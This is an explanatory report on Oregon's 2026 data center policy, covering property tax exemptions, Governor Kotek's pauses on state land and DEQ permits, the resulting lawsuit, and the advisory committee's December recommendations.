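Oregon publishes no single total for data centers' tax breaks. The figure most people used in 2026, at least $450 million in property tax for the year, came from Tax Fairness Oregon, which wants to end the exemptions. Its board president, Jody Wiser, presented the estimate to the committee in June. Wiser's *Its Time We Stop Giving Tax Breaks to Data Centers* attributes about $90 million to Hillsboro and $360 million to The Dalles, Prineville, and Umatilla and Morrow counties. A third of the total would otherwise have helped fund public schools.

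The Legislative Revenue Office, which gives lawmakers nonpartisan tax analysis, considered the estimate not unreasonable. That gives the estimate some credibility, but it is not an official figure.

Figures from Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, support the estimate. Two of its officials, Albertine and Held, told the committee that data centers saved $39.1 million through standard enterprise zones, $233.6 million through the long-term rural program and $32 million through the Strategic Investment Program. The total, about $305 million, seems to cover the previous year, for which Tax Fairness Oregon had estimated $330 million. The two totals are reasonably close, given that the agency's figure for the Strategic Investment Program subtracts some of the money companies paid back.

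County records also account for more than half of the $450 million. *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives* (Gorman, 2026) gives 2025 figures for the two counties with the most hyperscale development. Mike Gorman, Morrow County's assessor, decides whether a property meets the conditions for an exemption.

| 2025 | Morrow County | Umatilla County |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all taxable property | $4.20 billion | $8.65 billion |
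| Exempt value of data centers | $7.25 billion | $7.54 billion |
| Property tax on taxable property | $72.3 million | $140.1 million |
| Tax that exempt data centers would have owed | $123.6 million | $119.7 million |
| Payments they made instead | $23.9 million | $14.2 million |

Morrow County's exempt data center property is worth far more than all of its taxable property. The figure for taxable value matches the total in the county's tax records to within a dollar (Morrow County, 2025).

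The two counties' data centers paid back about 16 percent of the tax they avoided. The $450 million appears to leave out such payments, so the net loss would be smaller, about $380 million if companies across the state paid back the same share.

Accounts differ on whether the $450 million is for 2025 or 2026, possibly because Oregon's property tax year runs from July through June, so a 2025–26 tax bill covers part of both.

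Wirkkala and Ferreira found that data centers paid about $60 million in property tax statewide, not counting fees and negotiated payments. They paid $23 million in Morrow County, about 32 percent of all property tax collected there, and $20.6 million in Washington County, where it was 1.2 percent of the total.

### A $1 billion example

A hypothetical project shows how the exemption works over time. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center in Morrow County and gets a 15-year exemption through the long-term rural program. Assume the building costs $200 million and keeps its value, while the other $800 million goes to equipment that loses 20 percent of its remaining value each year and that the company doesn't replace.

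The example's tax rate and payments are calculated from Gorman's figures. Morrow County's exempt data centers would have owed about 1.7 percent of their value in tax, and their payments equaled about 19 percent of that tax. Real agreements vary, so the example assumes that this company pays the county average.

| Year | Value of building and equipment | Tax forgone | Payments instead |
|---|---|---|---|
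| 1 | $1 billion | $17.0 million | $3.3 million |
| 5 | $528 million | $9.0 million | $1.7 million |
| 10 | $307 million | $5.2 million | $1.0 million |
| 15 | $235 million | $4.0 million | $0.8 million |
| All 15 years | — | $117 million | $23 million |

In year 16 the property becomes fully taxable, and the company owes about $3.9 million in tax. A company that had replaced its servers would owe more, unless it got a new exemption for them, but the public would also have given up more tax before then.

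The assessor may then have to defend the valuation. Gorman told the committee that when exemptions end, companies increasingly appeal to the Oregon Tax Court. The state pays for the defense if its Department of Revenue valued the property. If the county valued it, the county pays for its own lawyers and experts, and it may owe the company a refund with interest if it loses.

Even a three-year exemption would cost $43 million in this example, more than a third of the 15-year total. But the company would owe about $10 million in tax in the fourth year instead of paying roughly $2 million in place of tax. The 2026 tax law moved new data centers toward this shorter term by barring them from the longer version of the standard enterprise zone exemption, according to Olen (2026), in *Revenue Impact of Proposed Legislation*. Once the temporary exclusion ends, they could get only the three-year version,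 which doesn't require payments in place of tax.

### Who loses the money

A tax break in one town costs the whole state money because of how Oregon funds schools. The state sets an amount per student and subtracts what a district collects locally. Suppose a district is due $100 million and raises $60 million from property tax. The state pays the other $40 million. If exemptions reduce the local share to $50 million, the state pays $50 million. (These are assumed figures.)

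Tricia Mooney, the superintendent in Hermiston, a city in Umatilla County, told the committee that exemptions therefore don't change how much money a school gets. She is right in the sense that Hermiston's schools don't lose out to others. But unless lawmakers add the extra $10 million to the school fund, every district has less. The Corvallis Advocate's *Oregon Offers Businesses Property Tax Incentives, they Cost Schools $275 Million* reported that the local school revenue lost to business exemptions in Crook County rose from $10 million in 2019 to $29 million in 2024.

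Some exempted companies must pay a school support fee of 15 to 30 percent of the tax they avoid. Mooney's district usually recommends 15 percent so that local officials can negotiate for other benefits with the rest. The lower fee makes sense for Hermiston because a higher one would mostly save the state money, but it means taxpayers elsewhere pay more for a deal they had no part in.

Host towns can gain a lot from these deals. In Boardman, one data center company is covering more than 80 percent of a $240 million school bond, and money from the agreements also helps people buy homes. Prineville collects $10 million to $12 million a year in franchise fees, which electric utilities pay to operate in the city, up from about $30,000 a month. But Gorman warned that a county that doesn't sponsor the enterprise zone may receive none of the negotiated money, even though its staff must check that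 companies meet the conditions.

### Would companies come without the tax breaks?

The public loses a net $94 million in the $1 billion example only if the company would have built in Morrow County without the exemption. If the exemption persuaded it to build there, the county would not otherwise have collected the $117 million in tax, and it gained $23 million in payments plus any tax the property owes later.

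Business Oregon officials told the committee that they couldn't prove whether incentives determine where companies build. Companies negotiate over incentives but don't disclose how much they matter. Wiser argued that Oregon would still be the best deal on the West Coast without incentives, because it has no sales tax and because California and Washington have data centers without giving them property tax exemptions. This is good evidence that some companies would still come to Oregon, but it doesn't show that they would choose Boardman or Prineville.

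Steve Forrester, Prineville's city manager, thought incentives had helped close the original deals, but he said Oregon was now in a stronger position and should ask companies for more up front. His view is easier to support than either extreme, because a tax break that helped persuade Meta when Prineville was new to data centers may be unnecessary now that the industry is established. In December, the committee recommended cutting the property tax breaks in half, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026).

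Lawmakers could change the tax breaks without pausing construction. They could stop granting new ones while they decided, which would prevent companies from locking in the old terms for another 15 years. The 2026 law paused new tax breaks only in standard enterprise zones. It appears to have left out the long-term rural program, which accounted for about three quarters of data centers' tax savings in Business Oregon's figures.

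## The governor's orders on state land and pollution permits

Kotek's support for local pauses, announced on August 7, did not affect most of Oregon's hyperscale capacity, because the counties that host it did not want to pause. She then used her own powers, stopping state agencies from providing land for data centers on September 8 and telling DEQ on October 9 to stop approving air and water permits for them. The October order mattered far more because it also applied to projects on private land. Two local governments in Eastern Oregon went to court over it.

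### The rally on September 8

The demonstrators outside the Capitol in Salem wanted the three-year statewide moratorium that four Democratic lawmakers had proposed in August. The organizers included Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and Oregon Rural Action. The Corvallis Advocate reported a crowd of roughly 100, while Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) reported several hundred. Food & Water Watch also claimed hundreds, though as an organizer it had an interest in reporting a large crowd.

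Kotek told the crowd that she supported a moratorium and that "the Legislature needs to step up next year". That made her the most prominent Democrat in state government to call for a sweeping bar on data centers, according to KLCC. She didn't say how long the moratorium should last or which data centers it should cover. She spoke two days before her advisory committee published its preliminary findings.

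Some people in the crowd shouted for the governor to declare a state of emergency. She announced an order on state land instead, and described it as "what I can do right now under Oregon law".

### The state-land pause

The order stops work on data center requests to buy, rent or lease state property, get a land-use permit there, or get an easement or right-of-way across it, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office. A data center on private land may need an easement or right-of-way for a power line, water pipe or fiber cable that crosses state property.

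The order applies only to requests that an agency had not yet approved, so companies could keep leases they had already signed. This avoided the kind of contract dispute that the state had risked when it ended the Salem land sale in July.

The pause lasts a little under ten months, through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature directs otherwise. Some coverage described it as roughly a year. The end date fits the legislative calendar, since regular sessions in odd-numbered years can last 160 days and lawmakers should finish in late June. But a new Oregon law normally can't take effect until at least 91 days after the session ends, unless lawmakers attach an emergency clause, so Kotek might have to extend the pause to avoid a gap before a new law takes effect.

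Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, wrote to agency heads the same day. She told them to stop work at once, send a status report by September 14, and mention any case where they weren't sure whether their work was connected to a data center. Kotek's office didn't yet know how many projects the order would affect. A spokesman told Willamette Week that the reports would help the governor find out.

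In mid-October The Corvallis Advocate reported, citing information from Kotek's office, that no state agency was considering a data center on state land or property. That could mean that no company had asked or that agencies had already set aside the requests they had, but there is no sign that the order stopped a particular project. It mainly kept state agencies from making another deal like the one in Salem.

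### What Eastern Oregon expected in September

Officials in Morrow County expected little to change. Tamra Mabbott, the county's planning director, didn't think any of the planned data centers involved state land. David Sykes, the county commission chair, told OPB that the state could do what it wanted with its own land but that decisions about private property belonged to local government. Jim Doherty, the former commissioner who had spoken at the rally, disagreed with Sykes about data centers but also doubted that the order would affect the county.

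Amazon was then planning another data center near Boardman. While the demonstrators were still at the Capitol, two Amazon managers prepared to defend the company's record at a hearing of a House committee on climate, energy and the environment. One, Courtney Lee, said that an Amazon data center uses less water than local agriculture, that the company pays for improvements to the electrical system, and that it runs its diesel generators only about 12 hours a year for testing and maintenance.

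The comparison with agriculture proves little, because irrigated farms use so much water that almost any building would use little by comparison. It also doesn't address Doherty's concern that cooling concentrates the nitrate already in the groundwater. Doherty believed that the generators ran far more than 12 hours a year, but OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) gives the same 12 hours for maintenance. DEQ describes a half-hour test every two weeks as normal practice, which adds up to 13 hours a year.

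Sykes was right about the September order. But a large data center on private land needs approval from both the county and DEQ, and a month later Kotek used the DEQ requirement.

### The October 9 letter

Kotek wrote to DEQ's director, Leah Feldon, on Friday, October 9, in reply to the agency's update on how it handles air permits. She told Feldon to stop approving air and water permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). The pause covers permits under both federal and state law, since DEQ issues both. Kotek also told the agency to stop processing applications from cities and counties that wanted to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers.

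The governor said she wanted time to "evaluate and digest" the advisory committee's recommendations, and she wanted to leave room for changes in law or regulation during the 2027 session. She had given the same reasons in August for supporting local pauses. Neither reason is a finding that new permits would harm the air or water, which could matter in court.

Kotek didn't announce the decision. Oregon Rural Action obtained the letter and circulated it on October 13, the day of her last debate with Drazan. It is unclear why Kotek kept quiet about an order that most voters would probably have liked, especially after announcing a much weaker one to a cheering crowd.

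OPB wrote that the letter covers all air and water pollution permits for these projects, but in a later statement to OPB the governor's office referred to "certain air and water permits within the agency's administrative authority". The difference could affect, for example, the stormwater permit that a builder generally needs from DEQ to clear an acre or more of land. A pause that includes those permits would stop almost any large new site; otherwise, a company that needs no other DEQ permit could start building.

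### Why a large data center needs an air permit

Data centers need air permits mainly because of their diesel generators. In July, DEQ air quality manager Ania Loyd told the advisory committee that the agency had permitted 39 data center campuses with a total of 2,482 large generators (*Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, 2026). Sixteen campuses are in Hillsboro and 16 are around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. The generators' total capacity was 6,328 megawatts, up from 2,970 in 2020 and 135 in 2012.

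A facility that could emit 100 tons or more of a major pollutant in a year normally falls under a stricter federal permit program. Oregon's data centers stay out of that program by accepting permits with binding limits on their generators' hours, fuel or emissions. Regulators call such a facility a "synthetic minor" source because it counts as a small polluter only while it obeys those limits. Without the permit, a large campus would not have these limits to keep it out of the stricter program.

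One of Amazon's existing sites in Boardman has 98 emergency generators, according to Oregon DEQ. If they are of average size for the state, together they can produce about 250 megawatts. If each emits 6 grams of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, per kilowatt-hour, running them all at full power would release about 1.65 tons an hour. Twelve hours of testing at that rate would release about 20 tons, well under the 100-ton limit, but running them through a blackout of two and a half days would reach it.

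DEQ has less control over generator use during that blackout than over testing. Permits cap testing and other non-emergency use at 100 hours a year, and most set a lower limit. At synthetic minor sources, DEQ doesn't regulate emergency operation, but the facility must keep its total annual emissions under 100 tons. Because companies use emergency generators so rarely, state and federal rules don't require pollution controls on them.

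Since 2025, DEQ has offered a simpler permit to companies that fit their generators with all three main control devices, which reduce nitrogen oxides, soot and other pollutants. It had issued none by July 2026, though Loyd said interest was growing. A pause on all air permits would also delay these cleaner projects. Kotek could have exempted them to give companies a reason to install the controls, but an exemption would not have addressed concerns about power, water or taxes.

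### Why wastewater permits matter

A data center that uses evaporative cooling produces wastewater, and its operator needs a water permit from DEQ to discharge that water to a river or spread it on land. Many data centers send it to a public treatment system instead, and the operator of that system holds the permit.

Kotek's instruction about cities and counties makes it harder for a data center to avoid the water part of the order by connecting to a city sewer instead of getting its own permit. A treatment plant whose permit already allows for the extra wastewater could presumably still accept it, but one that needed a new limit would have to wait.

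The instruction is less clear about the Port of Morrow, which is a special district, not a city or county. A narrow reading would exclude the port's permit, even though its wastewater is one of the main concerns in the basin.

### Amazon's proposed site near Boardman

The clearest test of the permit pause is the data center that Amazon was planning near Boardman. In early September, DEQ opened a public comment period on a draft air permit for the project. Residents sent dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing, and 700 people signed a petition for one, according to Oregon Rural Action. The group said the final decision was up to Feldon.

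The draft was therefore close to approval when Kotek wrote her letter. In November, DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB that under the pause, staff work on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage and then stop (*Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause*, 2026). Amazon's permit had already reached that stage, so the pause should have frozen it, and there were no reports by mid-November that DEQ had approved it.

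Sparrow's explanation also makes the pause look milder than the letter did. A company that applied in October might have waited months for a draft permit anyway, and it can still get one. When the pause ends in July, DEQ could have several drafts ready for public comment at once. Companies whose permits were nearly finished lose the most time.

### Which projects could go ahead

The permit pause doesn't close any data center or cancel any permit. The table shows how it probably applies to different kinds of projects, based on the reported terms of the letter and DEQ's explanation.

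| Project | Probable effect of the permit pause |
|---|---|
| Operating data center that makes no changes | None |
| New data center that already has its DEQ permits | Can build |
| New hyperscale site that still needs an air permit | DEQ can draft the permit but not approve it |
| Expansion that adds diesel generators | Same as for a new site |
| New servers in an existing building | None, if the generators and wastewater stay within current permits |
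| New site with batteries instead of generators | May not need an air permit, but could need a water permit |
| City treatment plant that needs a new permit to serve a data center | DEQ stops processing the application |

Data centers that use batteries for backup power could avoid much of the pause. Verrus had designed its Salem project this way, so it may need no air permit for generators. Many small data centers may not need a DEQ air permit either. Loyd's 39 campuses are far fewer than the 111 operating facilities in the ECOnorthwest study, partly because one campus can hold several buildings, and probably also because some facilities have too little backup power to require a permit.

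Cities and counties can also keep approving land use applications during the pause, and utilities can keep planning connections. A company that expects permits to resume in July could use the time to get everything else ready.

### Was this a statewide moratorium?

Kotek had said she couldn't issue a moratorium, but reporters thought she had. The Corvallis Advocate wrote that she had "effectively issued a moratorium", and the trade publication DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called it a "de facto" one. The description is fair for Amazon, because most hyperscale data centers can't be built without a DEQ permit, whoever owns the land. It is less accurate for small or battery-backed data centers, and it doesn't apply to projects that already have their permits.

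Kotek's claim that she lacked authority for a statewide moratorium can also be true. She stopped an agency from granting an approval that most large projects need, and her power to do that depends on what the law requires of the agency.

The state has the most freedom when it acts as a landowner, because companies have no general right to buy or lease its property. Kotek's September order therefore carried little legal risk, particularly since it did not affect approved deals.

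DEQ has much less freedom when it issues permits, because it is applying rules that limit what private companies may do on their own property. Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act lets courts order an agency to act if it has unlawfully refused to make a decision or unreasonably delayed one. DEQ can deny a permit to a data center that would break the pollution rules, but refusing to decide because the applicant is a data center would be harder to defend in court.

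A state of emergency, which the demonstrators wanted, would have given Kotek more power over DEQ. Oregon's broad legal definition of an emergency includes circumstances that threaten widespread injury, human suffering or financial loss. During a declared emergency, the governor has full authority over state agencies and can suspend their rules if following them would hinder the response. But Kotek would have had to explain why an industry that had grown in Oregon for 20 years was now an emergency, and why halting new buildings would relieve it. Opponents would surely have challenged the declaration too.

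New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already taken a similar step on July 14, when she signed an executive order that made New York the first state to pause part of the permitting process for large data centers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order applies only to facilities that use or could use 50 megawatts or more, and only to certain "discretionary" environmental approvals, which the agency has some choice about granting. Kotek's letter, as reported, has no size threshold and isn't limited to discretionary approvals. New York's order is a useful political precedent, but it is of little help in determining whether Oregon law allows the same thing.

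### The lawsuit over the permit pause

The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County petitioned a circuit court on November 11 to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. Their attorneys argue that Kotek imposed a "categorical suspension" without amending, suspending or repealing any of DEQ's rules, so DEQ must still judge each application on its merits.

The argument is about procedure and would apply even if a pause were good policy. The Environmental Quality Commission, whose members the governor appoints, writes DEQ's rules. To change them, it normally has to give notice and take public comment. It can adopt a temporary rule more quickly, but only for up to 180 days, and October 9 to July 1 is 265 days. Kotek issued her letter without using either procedure.

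The governor's office has said only that the pause is within DEQ's "administrative authority". It could also argue that agencies always decide which work to do first, that DEQ hasn't denied anyone a permit, and that staff are still drafting permits. A judge may not find a delay of less than nine months unreasonable, especially for permits that take a long time anyway.

This defense is stronger for early applications than for Amazon's. DEQ had already drafted the Boardman permit and shown it to the public, so a shortage of staff time would not explain why the agency stopped there. Kotek also gives the real reason in her letter: to wait for new policy. The petitioners seem to have a serious case on the merits, though the state might object that a city and a county are the wrong parties to bring it, since the permits most at stake belong to companies.

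A win might not help them much. A judge could order DEQ to decide an application, but probably not to approve it, and the state could appeal. The pause might end before the courts finished with the case. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### The warnings from Amazon and Umatilla

Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said Kotek had issued the order abruptly and without meaningful discussion with the workers, businesses and local governments it would affect. Kellogg also said the order would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs" and hundreds of permanent ones, and halt billions of dollars in investment.

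The job numbers are plausible for several large projects, going by ECOnorthwest's estimates for a typical hyperscale data center. But "eliminate" is accurate only if Amazon gives up on the projects. If Amazon waits, the jobs come later, which is still a loss for an electrician who needs work this winter.

Local officials in Eastern and Central Oregon told OPB that they felt blindsided, while Hillsboro's leaders welcomed the effort to slow the industry. On October 20, Umatilla's city council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss", wording that closely follows the state's definition of an emergency. The declaration couldn't overrule DEQ, but councilors hoped it would persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other cities with data centers, or prepare the way for legal action.

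Few residents came to the meeting. Two of the three who testified had concerns about data centers. One of them, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the city had come to rely too much on the industry's money.

The city's estimates of what it could lose are hard to compare:

| Estimate | Source |
|---|---|
| $2.5 million a year in tax payments | City officials, October |
| $12 million in water infrastructure improvements | City officials, October |
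| $5 billion in private funding | Udinmwen, October |
| More than $1.2 billion in additional private investment | Court petition by the city and county, November |

*Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the $5 billion figure and also reports that the city manager had ruled out bankruptcy. That figure may cover different projects from the $1.2 billion, which the city and county say they were still negotiating. All four figures are forecasts, and most of the investment would go into companies' own buildings and equipment, not the city's budget.

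The annual tax payments and water projects are a better measure of what residents could lose, though these may be delayed rather than lost. Megaw (2026), in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief*, reported that the pause could delay money the city wanted to use for tax relief. The city loses that money permanently only if a company builds somewhere else.

Outsiders may struggle to check such figures. On November 17 Oregon Rural Action announced that Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon. The agreements renew automatically every three years and stay in force for five years after either side ends them. In a 2017 email that the group obtained, an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager wastewater data unless the city signed a nondisclosure agreement. OPB reported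 that Amazon had since committed to stop using the agreements.

Oregon Rural Action supported the permit pause but didn't think it was enough. Kaleb Lay, the group's policy director, expected it to delay data center development until the Legislature could act, and wanted lawmakers to use the time to pass rules on water, electricity and secrecy. By early December the pause had delayed permits and prompted a lawsuit, but no company was confirmed to have cancelled an Oregon project because of it.

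## November and December 2026: re-election and the committee's final report

Kotek won reelection on November 3, less than four weeks after she told DEQ to stop approving data center permits. On December 2 her advisory committee recommended smaller tax breaks, an end to secrecy agreements and much closer oversight of the industry. The Legislature will take up the subject in January. Many members want to go further than the committee on taxes, but few seem to want a three-year moratorium.

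### The election

With most votes counted on November 6, Kotek led Christine Drazan by more than 8 percentage points, and Drazan conceded that afternoon, according to VanderHart's *‘I’m back to work’* (OPB, 2026). If that margin holds in the final count, it will be the best result for an Oregon candidate for governor in decades, slightly ahead of Ted Kulongoski's in 2006.

No poll or study shows that data centers decided the race. The Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026) lists homelessness, mental health and education as the themes of Kotek's campaign. By mid-October both candidates publicly supported a moratorium, so voters had no clear choice between a pause and no pause. Democrats also had a very good year, although Kotek argued that people had voted for her vision and not just against President Trump.

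The issue may have mattered more in some legislative races. Tammy Carpenter, who had announced the three-year moratorium proposal in August, campaigned on it and won her House seat in Washington County.

At her first press conference after the election, Kotek said lawmakers needed to pass "a bill around data center oversight and standards" within the first 60 days of the 2027 session. That request was narrower than the moratorium she supported at the September rally. She also said she would not "stand back and wait" for the Legislature. Critics had faulted her in 2025 for leaving a road funding bill to legislative leaders, who introduced it late in the session and failed to pass it.

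### No call for a statewide moratorium

The committee submitted its final report on December 2, according to the State of Oregon. The report appears not to address a statewide moratorium. Detailed accounts of its recommendations include neither a proposal for one nor an argument against one. Daily Tidings had reported in August that Kotek referred the question to the committee, but co-chair Margaret Hoffmann had already said it was outside the committee's charge.

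The committee's charge arguably allowed for more than that. *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (State of Oregon, 2026), the January document that set out the committee's task, described a need for siting criteria "before further development occurs". Supporters of a pause could fairly read this to mean that development should wait for the criteria.

The committee's members proposed conditions on new data centers instead of a halt. In an interview quoted by Focal News, Hoffmann said the state needed to send "a clear market signal" about the standards companies must meet. But parts of the final report also sound like an argument for a pause. Members wrote that rising demand threatens to consume Oregon's limited resources at a scale and speed "that are both unprecedented and unsustainable", as McNamara reported in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*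 (2026).

Conditions have little effect until lawmakers adopt them. A company that gets its approvals before then can build under the old rules unless an existing state or local pause blocks it.

No member is known to have dissented from the report. Dan Dorran, who chairs the Umatilla County commission, had the most obvious reasons to dissent. His county had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon, and three weeks earlier it had sued to restart DEQ permits. It is unconfirmed whether he supported every recommendation.

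### Halving the tax breaks

The committee wants to cut tax incentives by 50 percent for all future data centers, but accounts differ on what would be halved. McNamara, who cites the report's printed pages, describes a 50 percent cut in the incentives and a separate limit on how long they last. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026) reports that the committee would halve the length of the exemptions. McNamara's version is more likely to be right, because two days earlier Focal News, which publishes The Portland Focal, had also described a cut in the tax breaks themselves.

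The difference is worth millions of dollars per project. The hypothetical $1 billion data center in Morrow County would avoid $117 million in property tax over a 15-year exemption. If it had to pay half its tax each year, it would avoid about $58 million. If it got a full exemption for half as long, it would avoid about $81 million, because the equipment is worth the most when new.

The committee would also match the exemption period to the expected life of the property, so that the property eventually becomes taxable. This matters most for servers. In the same example, $800 million of equipment would still be worth about $410 million after a three-year exemption, and its owner would owe about $7 million in tax the next year. After a 15-year exemption, the equipment would be worth $28 million and the owner would owe less than $500,000. A building lasts much longer, so it could have a longer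 exemption and still be taxable for decades.

Under a third change, companies could claim the incentives only for their first set of computers, not replacements. Focal News pointed out that this could reduce the value of the tax breaks by far more than the headline 50 percent. If the example company bought another $800 million of servers after six years, it would owe about $13.6 million on them in the first year. Without this rule, a company could keep replacing its equipment during a long exemption and pay no property tax on any of it.

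None of this would much reduce the roughly $450 million that data centers already save each year, because the 50 percent cut applies to future development. Lawmakers would also have to decide which projects count as future development. NTT signed contracts with Hillsboro in April for exemptions that run as late as 2051. If those contracts survive the lawsuit over them, the company will presumably argue that the new limits don't apply.

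### The school fee

The committee proposes a standard school support fee equal to 30 percent of the property tax a company would owe without an incentive. Local officials can currently set the fee as low as 15 percent for the companies that have to pay it, but the proposal would end that choice.

The fee and the 50 percent cut together could leave companies with a much smaller tax break than either would alone. The example company would owe $17 million in its first year without an exemption. With a 50 percent break, it would pay $8.5 million in tax. A fee of 30 percent of the full $17 million would add $5.1 million, reducing the total saving to 20 percent. The Portland Focal describes the fee as 30 percent of the tax the company is excused from paying, which would make the fee about $2.6 million and the total saving 35 percent. A bill would need to specify how the fee is calculated.

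Under Oregon's school funding formula, a higher fee would mostly save the state money. Students would benefit only if lawmakers left the savings in the school fund.

### Why keep any tax break?

The committee would keep some incentives so that local governments have something to bargain with. Sam Diaz, executive director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, urged lawmakers to eliminate all the incentives and spend the money on public infrastructure such as high-speed rail, which he said would create more jobs.

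If a company would build anyway, the bargaining argument is weak for the public as a whole, since the example company's payments are less than a fifth of the tax it avoids. The argument makes more sense to a city council, which has to share property tax with other local bodies but can direct negotiated money to projects it chooses. This helps explain why towns defend deals that look poor to state officials. A smaller tax break with a fixed school fee would leave towns with less to bargain with.

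### Secrecy and ownership

The committee wants to prohibit public bodies and officials from signing nondisclosure agreements "that conceal public resource impacts". Under this rule, a city could not promise to hide how much water or power a project would use, but an agreement that protected the design of a company's servers might still be legal.

Existing agreements may be harder to deal with, because a law against "entering into" them might not cover those that renew automatically, as Amazon's agreements with Umatilla and other local governments do. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making the secrecy terms unenforceable, though companies might challenge that as interference with a contract.

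Companies would also have to name their ultimate parent corporation and its registered headquarters in permit applications, land use filings and requests for tax incentives. Companies can now apply under names that give residents almost no information, such as SI POR03E and POR03F, which submitted two of Hillsboro's spring applications. With the parent's name, a council could compare a company's promises with its record elsewhere, but it wouldn't necessarily know the tenant, which in a wholesale data center may be a different company.

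### Water reports and a state office

Data centers would report each month how much water they take in, consume and return as wastewater. Monthly figures would show summer peaks that can't be seen in an annual total. The committee also wants long-term forecasts of water demand, which a city would need before investing in new wells or pipes.

These reports would be less useful in the Lower Umatilla Basin, where the main worry is nitrate. The measures McNamara lists are volumes of water, which don't show how much nitrate the water contains, so DEQ would still need to test the wastewater.

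The committee proposes a public dashboard and a new Oregon Data Center Office, which would oversee the industry and be paid for by it. Its disclosure proposals include electricity demand, peak capacity, backup generation and the value and length of each tax break, so the office could replace many of the estimates the state had to rely on in 2026. The Oregon Public Utility Commission already gets most of its money this way, from fees on the companies it regulates. The new office's independence would depend on whether the Legislature set the fee by law or let the companies negotiate it.

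### Clean energy and diesel generators

New data centers would have to run on clean energy, and existing ones would switch to it over four years. A requirement on the data centers themselves would also cover those served by consumer-owned utilities, which Oregon's clean electricity law leaves out. Some of the largest data centers in the state are served by these utilities.

The rule's strictness would depend on how the state counted clean energy. A data center could buy enough solar power to match its annual use and still draw on gas plants every night. An hour-by-hour standard would prevent that but cost more and require more storage. Reporting on the proposal doesn't make clear which standard the committee has in mind.

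Data centers would also pay into a grid modernization fund and use less power when the region is short of it. If they drew an average of 2,800 megawatts in 2030, as the ECOnorthwest study forecast, cutting 20 percent for a few hours on a very cold evening would free 560 megawatts. But if they did this by starting their diesel generators, the neighbors would be exposed to more smoke.

The committee would require renewable diesel in the generators by 2028 and phase out diesel generators altogether by 2029, according to The Portland Focal. Renewable diesel, which refiners make from fats and vegetable oils, lowers greenhouse gas emissions over the life of the fuel, but generators that burn it still emit soot and nitrogen oxides, so the 2029 phase-out would do more for air quality.

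It would also be very hard to meet with batteries alone. Oregon's data centers drew about 1,600 megawatts on average in 2025, so backing them all up for one day would take about 38,000 megawatt-hours of storage. That is roughly 96 grid batteries that can each supply 100 megawatts for four hours. Companies could use other kinds of backup or accept less than a day of supply, but those that serve hospitals and banks would probably resist a shorter supply.

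### Farmland and neighborhoods

The committee would bar data centers from high-value farmland, which The Portland Focal describes as the two most valuable classifications. Depending on the soil at each site, the rule could block some of the rural projects that developers had asked the state about by April. It might also increase competition for industrial land inside cities like Hillsboro.

A second land use proposal covers the area within 1,500 feet of homes and schools. Focal News called it a "review zone" on December 2, and The Portland Focal called it a "buffer" two days later. Officials could still approve a data center in a review zone, but a mandatory buffer would prohibit it. A 1,500-foot radius covers about 162 acres, so a strict buffer around every home could exclude much of Hillsboro's industrial land. Companies would also have to plan for removing or reusing a data center after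 it closed.

### What needs a law

The report's proposals do not take effect automatically. Most of the main ones need a vote of the Legislature to apply statewide, though cities and state agencies could start on a few of them. The table matches the proposals with the concerns behind the local pauses and the wider campaign for a pause.

| Proposal | Who could act | Concern it would address |
|---|---|---|
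| Smaller and shorter tax breaks | Legislature | Hillsboro residents' anger over exemptions |
| 30 percent school fee | Legislature | Lost school funding |
| Limits on nondisclosure agreements | Legislature; a council can also refuse to sign one | Secrecy in Salem |
| Naming the parent company | Legislature; agencies may be able to change their own forms | Secrecy |
| Monthly water reports | Legislature; a city may be able to require them from its own customers | Woodburn's water supply |
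| Clean energy and no diesel | Legislature | Climate goals and air pollution |
| Limits on farmland sites | Legislature, or possibly state land use regulators | Loss of farmland |
| Data center office | Legislature | Small governments' lack of information |

Hillsboro would still have to write its own rules on building height and design, and Woodburn would still need enough water. A city can get warning of a shortage from a monthly report, but it has to decide whether to refuse the next data center or pay for more supply.

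### The responses

Hoffmann presented the recommendations to legislators on December 3 and said she could not "overstate the energy footprint" of the data centers that companies might build in Oregon. As far as published accounts show, Kotek had not publicly endorsed or rejected individual recommendations by December 6. Her 60-day deadline remained in effect.

Most of the available comments from lawmakers and the industry predate the report. More than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, had drafted or backed their own plans, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). Rep. Willy Chotzen, who is coordinating the proposals in the House, said people "want us to take bold action". Rep. Lamar Wise said, "I think we need to tax the crap out of data centers."

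Some of these plans go well beyond the committee's. Legislators have proposed taxing data centers' equipment purchases or their energy and water use, and expanding the fees that support home efficiency and rooftop solar. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026) reported in late November that legislators also largely agree on ending the tax breaks. The committee's 50 percent cut may therefore become the moderate option, less than a year after Kotek resisted a temporary exclusion from one program.

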